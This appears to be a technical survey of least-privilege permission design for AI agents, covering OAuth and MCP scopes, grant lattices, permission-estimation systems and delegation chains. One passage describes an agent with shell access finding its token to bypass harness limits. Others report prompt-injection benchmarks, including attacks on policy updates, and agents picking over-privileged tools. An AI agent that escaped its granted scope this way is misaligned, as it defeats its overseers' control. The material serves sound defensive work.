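A covering grant is one that contains N. It is the least if every other covering grant contains it.

*Closure is sufficient.* Suppose 𝒢 is closed under intersection, and let N be any need set. At least one grant, U, covers N, and only finitely many grants do. If we intersect these grants one at a time, closure keeps each result in 𝒢, so the final result, M, is expressible. M contains N because every grant in the intersection does, and M lies inside each of those grants. M is therefore the least grant covering N, and it is unique by antisymmetry.

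*Closure is necessary.* Suppose every need set has a least covering grant. Take any two grants A and B in 𝒢, and let N = A ∩ B. Both A and B cover N, so the least covering grant M lies inside both, and M ⊆ N. M also covers N, so N ⊆ M. Therefore M = N = A ∩ B, and the intersection is in 𝒢.

The second half of the proof also locates the problem when a system fails. If A ∩ B is not expressible, a task that needs exactly A ∩ B has no least grant. In the bundle example, {L, C} ∩ {L, D} = {L}, which is the ledger-reading task. In the role example, the missing intersection is {L, C}. (That system also lacks a role with all five permissions. Adding one would satisfy the proposition's condition on U, but {L, C} would still be missing.)

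A system can pass the test and still grant more than a task needs. A product whose only grant is full access passes, because that grant is always the least one available. A system with the grants ∅, {L}, {C}, {L, C, S} and U also passes, even though a task that needs {L, C} always gets outside mail as well. The test rules out ambiguity about which grant is least, but a designer has to check for excess permissions separately.

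The check is quicker when agents may combine bundles freely. If the bundles together contain every permission in U, the combinations are closed under intersection exactly when every atomic permission x has a least bundle, meaning one that contains x and lies inside every other bundle that contains x.

This is enough because the union of the least bundles for the permissions in N is the least grant that covers N. Any combination that covers N includes, for each x in N, some bundle containing x, so it contains the least bundle for x. It therefore contains the whole union, and by the proposition the combinations are closed. Conversely, if the combinations are closed, the need set {x} has a least covering combination. Some bundle in that combination contains x. That bundle alone covers {x}, so it contains the whole combination and therefore equals it, which makes it the least bundle for x.

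When a system has to stay below a ceiling that no grant matches exactly, it needs the greatest grant inside the ceiling. The same proof with unions in place of intersections shows that every ceiling has a unique greatest grant inside it exactly when ∅ is expressible and the grants are closed under union. Letting agents combine bundles guarantees this, but it does not guarantee a least grant that covers a task. The greatest grant below a ceiling may also be too small for the task. With the bundles {L, C} and {L, D} and a ceiling of {L}, for example, the only possible grant is ∅.

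### OAuth and MCP scopes

The OAuth standard lets a user authorise a program to act on an online account without giving it the password. The program's access token can carry several scopes, so its permissions are the union of those scopes. Users increasingly choose which scopes to grant. Google (2025) announced consent screens for web apps and Workspace add-ons that let users approve individual scopes.

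Google's documentation makes the quick test easy to apply, because the page for each operation lists the scopes that authorise it, any one of which is enough. The test is whether one scope on the list is contained in all the others. The table below gives the Gmail results. It omits the two broadest scopes, `gmail.modify` and full mailbox access, which every operation in the table accepts.

| Operation | Other accepted scopes | Least scope |
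| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a label, standard interface | `gmail.labels` | `gmail.labels` |
| List labels, standard interface | `gmail.labels`, `gmail.metadata`, `gmail.readonly` | none |
| List drafts, standard interface | `gmail.compose`, `gmail.readonly` | none |
| List labels, MCP | the three above for labels, and `gmail.labels.readonly` | `gmail.labels.readonly` |
| List drafts, MCP | the two above for drafts, `gmail.drafts` and `gmail.drafts.readonly` | `gmail.drafts.readonly` |

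Gmail labels are tags that users put on their mail, not security labels. In the March 2025 version of Google's *Method: users.labels.list*, a program that only needs to list them can use either of two minimal scopes, `gmail.labels` or `gmail.metadata`. Of the two, only `gmail.labels` also lets the program create labels, according to the scope list in Google's *Method: users.labels.create*, and only `gmail.metadata` also lets it read message headers.

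Listing drafts has the same problem. Google's *Method: users.drafts.list* accepts `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending mail, and `gmail.readonly`, which allows reading all mail. An agent that only has to count drafts must therefore be given permission either to send mail or to read all of it.

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. For these two operations, set inclusion does not determine which scope is narrowest. Google also sorts scopes by sensitivity, which identifies the less sensitive scope for labels, since `gmail.labels` is "non-sensitive" and `gmail.metadata` is "restricted". This does not help with drafts, because `gmail.compose` and `gmail.readonly` are both restricted.

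Adding a narrow scope can create the ambiguity. Judging by Google's descriptions, the other four scopes that allow listing labels are nested, with `gmail.metadata` inside `gmail.readonly`, then `gmail.modify`, then full access. Without `gmail.labels`, `gmail.metadata` would be the least scope for listing labels. Google added a labels scope in March 2015 for apps that did not need the full mailbox, according to its *Gmail API release notes*. This gave programs that edit labels a much narrower scope but left programs that only list them with no least scope.

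Google has since defined scopes for the missing intersections, at least for MCP. Its Gmail MCP server entered developer preview in April 2026, and the *MCP Tools Reference* includes `gmail.labels.readonly` among the scopes for listing labels. Judging by its name, this scope covers exactly what `gmail.labels` and `gmail.metadata` have in common. `gmail.drafts.readonly` similarly appears to cover the overlap between composing mail and reading it.

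Developers may not request the least scope even when one exists. In its setup instructions for the same server, Google tells them to add both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. An agent configured this way has a token that lets it read all the user's mail and send new messages, even if its only task is to list drafts.

Google Drive has a separate scope for some overlaps between permissions but not for others. Labels in Drive are metadata on files, and Google lists five scopes that let a program read them. One is `drive.metadata`, which also allows changes to the metadata, and another is `drive.readonly`, which also allows reading file contents. The overlap of these two has its own scope, `drive.metadata.readonly`. Another scope on the list, `drive.file`, gives access only to files that the user has opened or shared with the app. To read the labels on one such file, a program could use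 `drive.file`, which also lets it edit the file, or `drive.metadata.readonly`, which also covers the metadata of every other file. None of the five scopes covers the overlap of these two, which is reading only the metadata of the chosen files.

### Path and command patterns

Patterns usually combine better than scopes, because folders and dates form trees. In a tree, either one branch contains the other or the two have nothing in common, so their intersection is the smaller branch or the empty set.

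AC4A's wildcard, written `?`, keeps this property when the patterns follow the same tree. `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers January in every year, and `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` covers the fifteenth of every month in 2026. Their intersection is

`Year(2026)::Month(January)::Day(15)`.

The general rule for intersecting two patterns applies level by level. A wildcard and a value give the value, two equal values give that value, and two different values make the whole intersection empty. If one pattern is shorter, wildcards fill the missing levels.

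The property can fail when a system arranges the same resources in two ways. In AC4A's credit card example, a user can grant access to transactions by month or to the k most recent ones. Suppose an agent has to check the last payment made in January 2026, and two more payments followed in February. `Recent(3)` covers the January payment and the two newer ones. `Year(2026)::Month(January)` covers it and all the other January payments. Neither grant contains the other, and no pattern covers only that payment. The overlap also changes over time, because the next payment pushes the January one out of `Recent(3)`.

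Command patterns are safe in the same way if a wildcard can appear only at the end. `git log *` lies inside `git *`, and neither overlaps `npm *`. If wildcards can also appear in the middle, two patterns can overlap in a way that no single pattern matches exactly. For example, in a language where a star stands for any text, `git * main` and `git push *` both match `git push origin main` and `git push main`. The pattern `git push * main` matches the first command but not the second, so covering the exact overlap takes a list of two patterns, `git push * main` and `git push main`. A harness that accepts only one pattern per grant would therefore fail the test here, while one that accepts lists would pass.

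### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to add the missing intersections, as in Denning's derivation of missing classes. If an agent can hold only one role at a time, this may require many roles. With twenty permissions and twenty roles that each omit a different permission, intersecting the roles produces every proper subset of the permissions, which is more than a million grants.

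If agents may combine bundles, far fewer additions are enough. For each permission x, the designer adds the intersection of all the bundles that contain x, which means at most one new bundle per permission. These additions create no new gaps, because if the new bundle for y contains x, every original bundle that contains y also contains x, so the new bundle for x lies inside the one for y. In the example with twenty roles, the additions are the twenty single permissions.

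Existing users' tokens also keep their broad scope when a narrower one becomes available. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* recommends that developers revoke the old token and ask users for consent again.

A second repair is to use finer atoms and let agents hold any combination of them. Every subset is then expressible, so the least grant for a task is its need set. However, somebody must define, explain and approve many more permissions. For example, AC4A cannot currently express the condition "check out, if the total is under $200", so the application would have to define checkout under $200 as a separate resource type.

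Splitting a permission also doesn't narrow the grants that already include it. Sharma and Grossman describe a calendar that adds a resource type for working hours under each day. Everyone with permission for a day automatically gets permission for its working hours. This avoids breaking existing agents, but it gives them access to information that nobody considered when approving the original grant.

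The third repair is to check each request against every grant in turn, without creating a role for their overlap. This works because a request lies in A ∩ B exactly when it lies in both A and B. Agent libOS requires each operation to satisfy both the agent's resource permissions and a ceiling for its current task, so the ceiling can restrict the agent's permissions but cannot add to them.

AC4A does the equivalent for unions. Suppose a call reads the calendar from 1 January to 15 February, and the user has granted January and February as separate permissions. AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts each grant. Subtracting January leaves 1 to 15 February, and subtracting February leaves nothing, so the call may run. Each application supplies its own subtraction function, which takes a need and a grant and returns the part of the need that the grant doesn't cover.

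Sharma and Grossman state that this check is sound as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak. A function that always returned the empty set would satisfy it, and an agent with one read permission could then read everything in the application. The condition that makes the check safe is

Need − Have ⊆ Remaining,

so that the function never discards anything still uncovered. It follows that rounding a granted interval up is unsafe, although Sharma and Grossman count it as sound.

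A subtraction function may safely return too much, but its answer can then depend on the order of the grants. For example, a function might be able to subtract a month only from the start of an interval. If the need is January to March and the grants are processed in the order January, February, March, nothing is left. In the order February, January, March, the function removes only January, because neither February nor March is at the start of the interval when it is processed. The system then refuses a call that the grants cover. Exact subtraction avoids this because it always leaves the need minus the union of the grants.

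Evaluating grants together is harder when permissions leave the program that checks them. A consent screen cannot show an unnamed intersection as a single item, and an ordinary OAuth token cannot carry one, because adding scopes to a token only widens what it permits. Every service that makes a decision therefore has to receive both grants. Wei and Xiong prove that a receiving service will permit more than intended if its vocabulary has no equivalent for a restriction and the translation drops that restriction.

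With the Gmail server, for example, a harness could enable only the `list_drafts` tool for an agent whose token has the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` scopes. As long as every request goes through the harness, the agent can only list drafts. But if the agent also has a shell and can find the token, it can call Gmail directly and read or send mail. In Wei and Xiong's design, a separate custodian holds the credentials and either carries out approved calls or passes them on, so the agent never has a token.

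## Finding the smallest grant for a task

Once a product's grants combine properly, a system still has to choose one for each task. Intersecting the permission sets of the user, the agent and the organisation gives only a ceiling, so the search for the least grant has to start from the need set:

1. Estimate the need set N.
2. Find the smallest expressible grant G that covers N.
3. Check that G lies within the ceiling K.
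4. If it does, issue G. Otherwise ask for more authority or refuse the task.

When N has a least covering grant G, the check in step 3 is reliable because every other covering grant contains G, so if G exceeds the ceiling, they all do. When there are several minimal grants, the same check can refuse a task that the system could have permitted. Suppose an agent may combine the bundles {L, C} and {L, D}, its task needs only L, and its ceiling is {L, W, D}. A system that chooses {L, C} in step 2 will reject it in step 3, although {L, D} is within the ceiling. Discarding every bundle that exceeds the ceiling before the search begins prevents this error.

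The search can also fail when N lies within K but the scopes are too coarse for any expressible grant to cover N without exceeding K. A user who then raised the ceiling would approve permissions that the task doesn't need, so it is better to add a narrower scope or check each call individually.

### When several grants are minimal

The uniqueness test in the previous section shows whether a task can have several minimal grants, but not how often this happens. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures this using the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu built tasks from groups of related operations, such as all the methods for one type of resource, and enumerated the minimal grants for each task. There was no unique least grant for 3.2% of the Google tasks and, depending on the authorisation mode, 29.8–33.3%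 of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Deployed agents have a different mix of tasks, so their rate could be higher or lower.

The competing grants can differ greatly in size. In one Graph mode, a program that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use either a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and neither permission contains the other. Microsoft gives both the highest of its four privilege levels, so the levels can't be used to choose between them.

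A system can choose between minimal grants by giving each surplus permission a weight and picking the grant with the lowest total. Suppose an agent has to draft a reminder from text in the request, which takes only D, and the finance system offers the roles {L, C, D} and {S, D}. Both are minimal, but the first adds access to the ledger and the contracts, and the second adds outside mail.

| Cost of L, C and S | Surplus cost of {L, C, D} | Surplus cost of {S, D} | Choice |
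| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | {S, D} |
| 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 5 | {L, C, D} |
| 1, 6, 5 | 7 | 5 | {S, D} |

The first role is the better choice exactly when the total harm assigned to L and C is less than the harm assigned to S. Somebody has to assign these values, because set inclusion doesn't rank the harms. Adding them also assumes that a permission is equally harmful whatever else the agent holds, but outside mail is more dangerous for an agent that can read the ledger.

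Xu gives a real case of the same kind. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a program can use the `bigquery` scope, which authorises 286 methods, or `cloud-platform.read-only`, which authorises 565. By Xu's count, 144 of the first scope's methods change something, against 61 of the second's. If each method that changes something costs w and each of the others costs 1, the totals are

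`bigquery`: 142 + 144w

`cloud-platform.read-only`: 504 + 61w.

The broader scope becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 4.4, and two sensible administrators could easily disagree about whether w is that high. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### How hard the search is

Finding *a* minimal grant is easy. The procedure starts by allowing every permission under the ceiling, then goes through the permissions outside N one at a time. It bans each one if the scopes that contain neither it nor any permission already banned still cover N, and otherwise keeps it. At the end, it grants all the scopes that remain.

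The result is minimal because the procedure keeps a surplus permission only when banning it would leave part of N uncovered. Later bans remove more scopes, so banning that permission at the end would also leave part of N uncovered.

The order of the list determines which grant results. In the reminder example, trying to ban S first gives {L, C, D}, while trying to ban L or C first gives {S, D}. The first permission on the list ends up in the grant only if every sufficient grant under the ceiling includes it. This method suits an administrator who can rank permissions by danger but can't assign each one a number.

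Finding the grant with the fewest roles or surplus permissions is a covering problem, which researchers on role-based access control call the user authorization query problem. *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2021) defines it as deciding whether some set of roles covers the required permissions (the need set) and stays within an upper bound (the ceiling), given limits on the number of roles and the number of surplus permissions. The paper credits Du and Joshi with proving that minimising the number of roles is NP-hard, and Chen and Crampton with proving the same for surplus permissions. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case.

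Minimising surplus permissions is NP-hard, which can be shown by reduction from set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether k sets from a collection can together cover all the elements. The elements become the permissions the task needs, and each set becomes a role with one extra permission of its own that the task doesn't need. Any choice of k roles then has exactly k surplus permissions, so a program that could always minimise the surplus could also solve set cover.

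Crampton and colleagues use this construction to prove a stronger result, W[2]-hardness, which makes it very unlikely that an algorithm could be fast whenever the permitted surplus is small. The problem remains hard in a similar sense even when each role has at most three permissions and the need set is small.

If a grant can combine any number of roles, the search is manageable when few roles include permissions outside the need set. Roles that lie entirely inside the need set add no surplus, so the system can take them all and try only the combinations of the remaining r roles. There are 2ʳ such combinations, which is practical to search for ten roles but not for a hundred without a better method.

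Designing good roles is also hard. Role mining, the task of finding a small set of roles that reproduces existing permissions, is NP-hard in many versions, according to *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024). *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) proves that it stays hard when the number of permissions per role is limited.

These results describe the worst case, and the problem seems to be much easier for agent permissions. Xu enumerated the minimal grants exactly, and no task reached the search limit. Xu also simulated 23,448 Google workflows in which a program took the narrowest available grant at each step. The program ended with a minimum for the whole workflow 98.8–99.5% of the time.

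### MiniScope's solver

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, apply this kind of search to agents. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the OAuth scopes that authorise each call, using a hierarchy in which one scope sits above another if it authorises all the same methods and more. It then chooses the scopes that minimise

Σ cost(s) · x(s),

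where x(s) is 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. The chosen scopes must authorise every planned call. If this requires anything new, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for the session or permanently.

Each scope has a weight based on the number of methods it authorises. If the weight is simply that number, the solver can choose an unnecessarily large grant, because it counts a method twice when two chosen scopes include it. Suppose a plan needs {L, C} and the scopes are {L, W, D}, {C, W, D} and {L, C, W, S, D}. The first two have a total weight of 3 + 3 = 6 and the third has a weight of 5, so the solver chooses the third. But the first two together grant only {L, C, W, D}, which leaves out S, outside mail. Counting each method once, however many chosen scopes include it, would fix this.

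The solver also keeps scopes the user granted earlier that are still in force, so it finds the smallest addition to those scopes rather than the smallest grant for the new task. If a user always clicks "Always allow", the agent ends up with every scope that any past task required.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They gave five language models the same plans and lists of scopes, and compared the models' choices with the solver's. Proprietary models from 2025 matched the solver in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The proprietary models rarely granted too little, except for Outlook's mail and calendar, but they often granted too much. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's grants allowed 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. The comparison treats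 the solver's answers as correct, so it can't reveal the solver's errors.

Zhu and colleagues also examined nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found surplus permissions in six. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 methods but needed only 32. The surplus included rights to change and delete mail, although the connector was advertised only for reading it.

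MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, it prompted the simulated user to confirm 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious that user was. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agents completed or how many attacks succeeded. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for such systems and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

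### How the need depends on the plan

MiniScope treats both the model and its plan as untrusted, but it still bases the grant on that plan. If the agent in Wei and Xiong's report example plans to use the hosted analysis service, MiniScope will ask the user to allow outside mail, and only the user can object that the report doesn't require it.

A system could ask the agent for several plans and discard any whose need set contains another's. This would eliminate the hosted plan, {L, S, D}, and keep the local one, {L, D}. But some plans have incomparable needs. An agent that has to note a supplier's price could look it up in the contract, which requires {C, D}, or on the supplier's website, which requires {W, D}. Adding a narrower scope doesn't help, because the intersection, {D}, is not enough for either plan, so someone has to decide whether reading contracts or fetching web pages is the greater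 risk.

Agents don't reliably choose the less privileged option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

Models do better when they only have to choose a grant from a list. Xu offered six frontier models several sufficient grants for each of 285 Graph tasks and asked for the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu then scored the choices by how many operations they allowed, how many of those change something, how many services they reached, and their access to administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. The models could evidently recognise grants that were larger than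 necessary, but a fixed rule would be safer for choosing between minimal ones.

### Estimating the need from the request

Enforcing a known limit seems to be the easier part of the problem. In tests of Agent libOS, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no false denials, out of 119 cases each. The program that hosts the agent supplies the limit for each task, so these tests don't show how well anyone can estimate which permissions a new request needs.

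A system can avoid depending on the agent's plan by estimating the permissions a task needs from the user's request alone. If it does this before the agent reads any outside material, a malicious web page can't influence the estimate. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts the permissions a coding agent will need for a task before any text from the code repository is available, then turns the prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a classifier that examines the task with role-based ceilings and a list of prohibited combinations.

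*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) treats the estimate as a search problem. A text encoder, trained to place requests close to the permissions they require, converts the request and each permission's description into vectors. CAPMAS then grants up to k of the closest permissions, limited to those the user already holds, stopping earlier if the similarity drops sharply from one permission to the next.

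Veski and colleagues tested this on ASTRA, a dataset of synthetic tasks with 1,217 tools. No request in the dataset needed more than three permissions. The last column of the table below converts their percentages into approximate numbers of permissions.

| Maximum k | Requests that got every needed permission | Surplus as a share of permissions granted | Surplus permissions per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
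| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% | 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% | 6 |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% | 13 |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% | 40 |

With k = 10, the grant is too narrow for about one request in eleven, yet three quarters of the permissions granted are surplus. Results were similar on a second dataset with 3,176 tools, where 92.3% of requests got everything they needed and 73.8% of the permissions granted were surplus. When Veski and colleagues withheld the tested tools from training, coverage on ASTRA fell to 83.5%. A language model that chose permissions directly from the ASTRA tool descriptions covered only 37.4% of requests.

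Veski and colleagues emphasise that CAPMAS removes 99.5% of unnecessary privileges compared with giving agents everything the user holds. This is a weak test when the user holds more than a thousand permissions, because granting *any* ten of them would cut the total by about 99%. Capping the number of permissions also doesn't limit the harm they can do, since one surplus permission might let the agent delete a database. CAPMAS relies on agents to narrow the grant further when they delegate. The evaluation counts a request as successful if the grant covers the permissions listed for that request, and it includes no attacks.

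### Revising the estimate during the task

Some needs become clear only after the work has started. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the request itself justifies only finding that email. The list may then call for reading other mail and posting a summary on Slack. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model therefore writes an initial policy from the request and proposes changes as results come in.

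A solver compares A(P), the set of calls that the current policy P allows, with A(P′), the set that the proposed policy P′ would allow. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Progent treats any other change, including one between incomparable policies, as an expansion, which needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. For example, replacing permission to mail Alice with permission to mail Bob needs approval because it allows something new, even though the policy stays the same size.

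Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material agents read, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, which covers everyday work such as banking and email, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that on both benchmarks the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it.

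They obtained these results with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, they also compared other settings:

- Keeping the initial policy fixed reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Agents completed fewer tasks than with automatic approval, which suggests that the first estimate was sometimes too narrow.
- Applying narrowings but rejecting every expansion allowed fewer attacks than automatic approval.
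- Having a security-conscious person review the initial policy and every expansion stopped all the attacks.

Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take far less effort than approving every call.

Attack success measures over-granting only indirectly, because a surplus permission affects it only if one of the benchmark's attacks exploits that permission. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, whether or not the task needed them. They don't report how much of each policy was surplus.

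*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. The subset test prevents this without approval, but it doesn't show the approver whether the task requires the expansion. Shi and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the update process, again with automatic approval, and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs, such as one that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

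## Passing permissions from one agent to another

Agents often delegate part of their work to other agents. For example, a user gives a job to a planning agent, the planner gives part of it to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent may call a service that starts another agent. The usual rule for such chains is *attenuation*, which means a delegation may narrow authority but never widen it.

### Intersection along the chain

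A system can enforce attenuation by keeping a record for each party and combining the records in order:

1. Record each party's permission set, its expiry time and its *obligations*, which are conditions on using a permission, such as approval by a person.
2. Intersect the permission sets.
3. Keep the earliest expiry time.
4. Take the union of the obligations.

Obligations combine by union because each one makes a permission harder to use. An agent that needs approval to send outside mail has less authority than one that doesn't. In Wei and Xiong's order on grants, one grant lies below another if its permissions are a subset of the other's, its obligations are a superset of the other's, and it is valid only when the other is. The combined record is the meet of the separate records in this order, which is the greatest grant that lies below them all.

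Suppose the finance user delegates to a planner, which delegates to a sub-agent:

| Party | Permissions | Expiry | Obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | {L, C, W, S, D} | 17:00 | none |
| Planner | {L, C, S, D} | 15:00 | a person approves outside mail |
| Sub-agent | {L, W, S, D} | 16:00 | log every reading of the ledger |

The user and the planner share {L, C, S, D}. Intersecting this with the sub-agent's set gives {L, S, D}, which the sub-agent may use until 15:00, subject to both obligations.

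**Proposition.** No link in the chain can add authority.

*Proof.* Let G₀ be the user's record, and let Gₙ be the result of combining the records up to party n. We show by induction that Gₙ ≤ G₀ for every n. This holds for n = 0 because G₀ ≤ G₀. Suppose it holds for n. Adding the next party's record can change Gₙ only by removing permissions, bringing the expiry forward or adding obligations. So Gₙ₊₁ ≤ Gₙ, and by transitivity Gₙ₊₁ ≤ G₀. The same argument can start from any party in the chain, so no later party can restore what an earlier one lacked.

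Wei and Xiong prove this for delegations that branch as well. They add that no sequence of calls can have an effect outside the original grant, as long as a checkpoint verifies the credential and tests every call against it. The credential has to list the actual restrictions, because the checkpoint can't determine from a scope name such as "may send mail" whom the agent may write to. Limits on totals also need a shared count, because two sub-agents that may each make one purchase can make two in total.

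The result can still be larger than the task requires. If the sub-agent's task needs only {L, D}, it receives S as well, simply because all three parties hold it. The planner can prevent this by adding the need set to the intersection:

{L, S, D} ∩ {L, D} = {L, D}.

The chain also removes W, although the user and the sub-agent both hold it. If the task did need public price lists, the planner would need W just to pass it on. The planner could then fetch web pages itself, including any that contain malicious text. To avoid this, a system could record separately what each party may use and what it may pass on. The sub-agent's authority would then be the intersection of what it may use and what every earlier party may pass on.

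### Tallam's composite principal

Krti Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls the whole chain a *composite principal*. Tallam argues that existing policy engines reduce a chain to one of its members, usually the latest caller, and so lose the information needed to work out what the chain permits.

Each entry in a composite principal identifies a party and records the capability set Kᵢ that it held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and how long the delegation lasts. The party making a delegation signs the new entry. The system removes expired capabilities from every set and then computes the effective capability set:

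K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

Tallam also requires Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ at every step, and the system rejects a delegation that breaks this rule as malformed. The finance chain breaks it because the sub-agent's set contains W and the planner's does not, so a system following Tallam's rule would reject the delegation, whereas plain intersection would trim it to {L, S, D}. Rejecting the delegation alerts someone to the mistake. Trimming it lets the work continue, but the sub-agent may turn out to lack a permission it needs partway through the task.

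If every set lies inside the one before it, the intersection is just the last set, but computing it still matters because delegations expire. Tallam defines a delegation's lifetime as a duration and requires the child's to be no longer than the parent's. Suppose the user delegates to the planner at 09:00 for an hour, and the planner delegates to the sub-agent at 09:30, also for an hour. This satisfies the rule, but the sub-agent's entry lasts until 10:30. Taking the intersection ends the sub-agent's access at 10:00, when the planner's entry expires.

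### What the lattice claim adds

Tallam calls the capability sets under attenuation a "monotone lattice". They form a lattice if every subset is available, as in the finance example, but delegation uses only meets, never a join, because Tallam's model has no operation that moves up the order.

The claim establishes only that grants are closed under intersection. In a finite system with a highest grant, this closure already guarantees that any two grants have a join, which is the intersection of all the grants that contain both. Tallam suggests using the lattice to check in advance that no agent can obtain a capability unless every party in its chain holds it, but that property follows directly from the definition of intersection.

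The formula for K* requires more than a lattice. For example, the grants built from the bundles {L, C} and {L, D} form a lattice that doesn't contain the bundles' intersection, {L}. If the parties in a chain hold those two bundles, no single token can express the chain's effective set. The system must either check both grants or reduce the sub-agent's token to the empty set.

Each of Tallam's capabilities consists of a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and a lifetime. If the planner may read the ledger for 60 minutes and the sub-agent for 30, these are two different capabilities, and a literal intersection of the two agents' sets contains neither. An implementation therefore has to compare capabilities part by part and keep the stricter value for each part.

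*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* makes such a comparison for *skills*, third-party extensions that give an agent new abilities. One skill can call another, so a research assistant might use a web search skill and a file-writing skill. For each resource, the called skill (the child) may not have a higher access level than the skill that calls it (the parent). A parent that can write files may therefore call a child that reads them, because "read" ranks below "write", even though the two are different entries.

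The same proof by induction shows that access can only shrink along a chain of skills. It also means that the research assistant must declare both web access and file writing, even if it only calls the other two skills. Before a skill is installed, the paper's tool, SkillFortify, infers from the code what access the skill needs and reports anything beyond what it declares. The check may miss a skill that constructs a web address or shell command while running, and the sandbox that would catch this is so far only a design.

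### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Intersection achieves little if a sub-agent can discard its narrow credential and present a broader one from earlier in the chain. *Macaroons*, a credential format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, prevent this with a sequence of keyed hashes. The issuing server keeps a secret key k and computes a signature

s₀ = H(k, identifier).

To narrow the credential, its holder adds a *caveat*, a condition such as "before 15:00", and replaces the signature with

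s₁ = H(s₀, caveat).

Each further caveat is signed with the latest signature as the key. The holder passes on only the identifier, the caveats and the last signature. The recipient can add another caveat but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier signature, which nobody can feasibly recover from a later one. When an agent uses the credential, the server recomputes the sequence from k and checks that every caveat holds. The allowed actions are therefore the intersection of the sets that each caveat allows. The planner can narrow a macaroon for its sub-agent without contacting the server.

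If the entries in a delegation chain are signed separately, someone can remove the last one without invalidating the earlier signatures, so the chain needs an extra safeguard. Tallam measured a similar weakness in an audit log whose records were linked by hashes. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one record, checking the links detected 88.2% of deletions but missed those at the end of the log. Separately attesting the latest record raised detection to 100%. For a delegation chain, the service can require the caller to prove that it is the last party named, so that a sub-agent can't pass itself off as the planner by removing its own entry.

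In OAuth *token exchange*, an agent submits its token to a server and asks for another that it can use or pass on. Tallam objects that only the requested scope narrows the new token, so a client may receive scopes that an intermediary in the chain never held. An authorisation server could compute the intersection of the scopes held along the chain, but the exchange alone doesn't ensure this. The *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft proposal for the IETF, the internet standards body, makes the same point about existing OAuth mechanisms. It proposes a message header that carries the whole chain, and fixed rules that each link must satisfy relative to its parent, so that a recipient can check every link offline.

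*AIP* (2026) uses both kinds of credential. For a single call to an MCP server, it uses a compact signed token, which a holder cannot narrow because any change invalidates the signature. For longer chains, it uses a token that lets each party append a block of rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. *InterSAGE* (2026) avoids the rule language by signing a capability boundary when it issues an agent's credential. Narrowing permissions later takes only a set intersection and a signature check each time. This is simpler to verify than a set of rules, but rules can express conditions that a list of capabilities cannot.

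Another design, cA2A, adds narrowing credentials to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google developed to let agents find each other and hand over tasks. The test figures that Wei and Xiong give for cA2A come from its designers, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, who present it in a technical report published by AgenTrust. The Linux Foundation identifies Siddique as chief platform officer of OPAQUE, a company that works on verifying how AI systems run.

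| System | Test of the rules | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tallam's policy engine | correct effective set for 5,000 of 5,000 random chains; rejected all 5,000 attempts to add authority | 5–15 microseconds per decision on average |
| *AIP* | rejected all 600 attacks | 0.22 milliseconds added to an MCP call |
| cA2A | attenuation checks on 5,400 generated chains; rejected replayed links and links spliced in from other chains | about 0.22 milliseconds per link |

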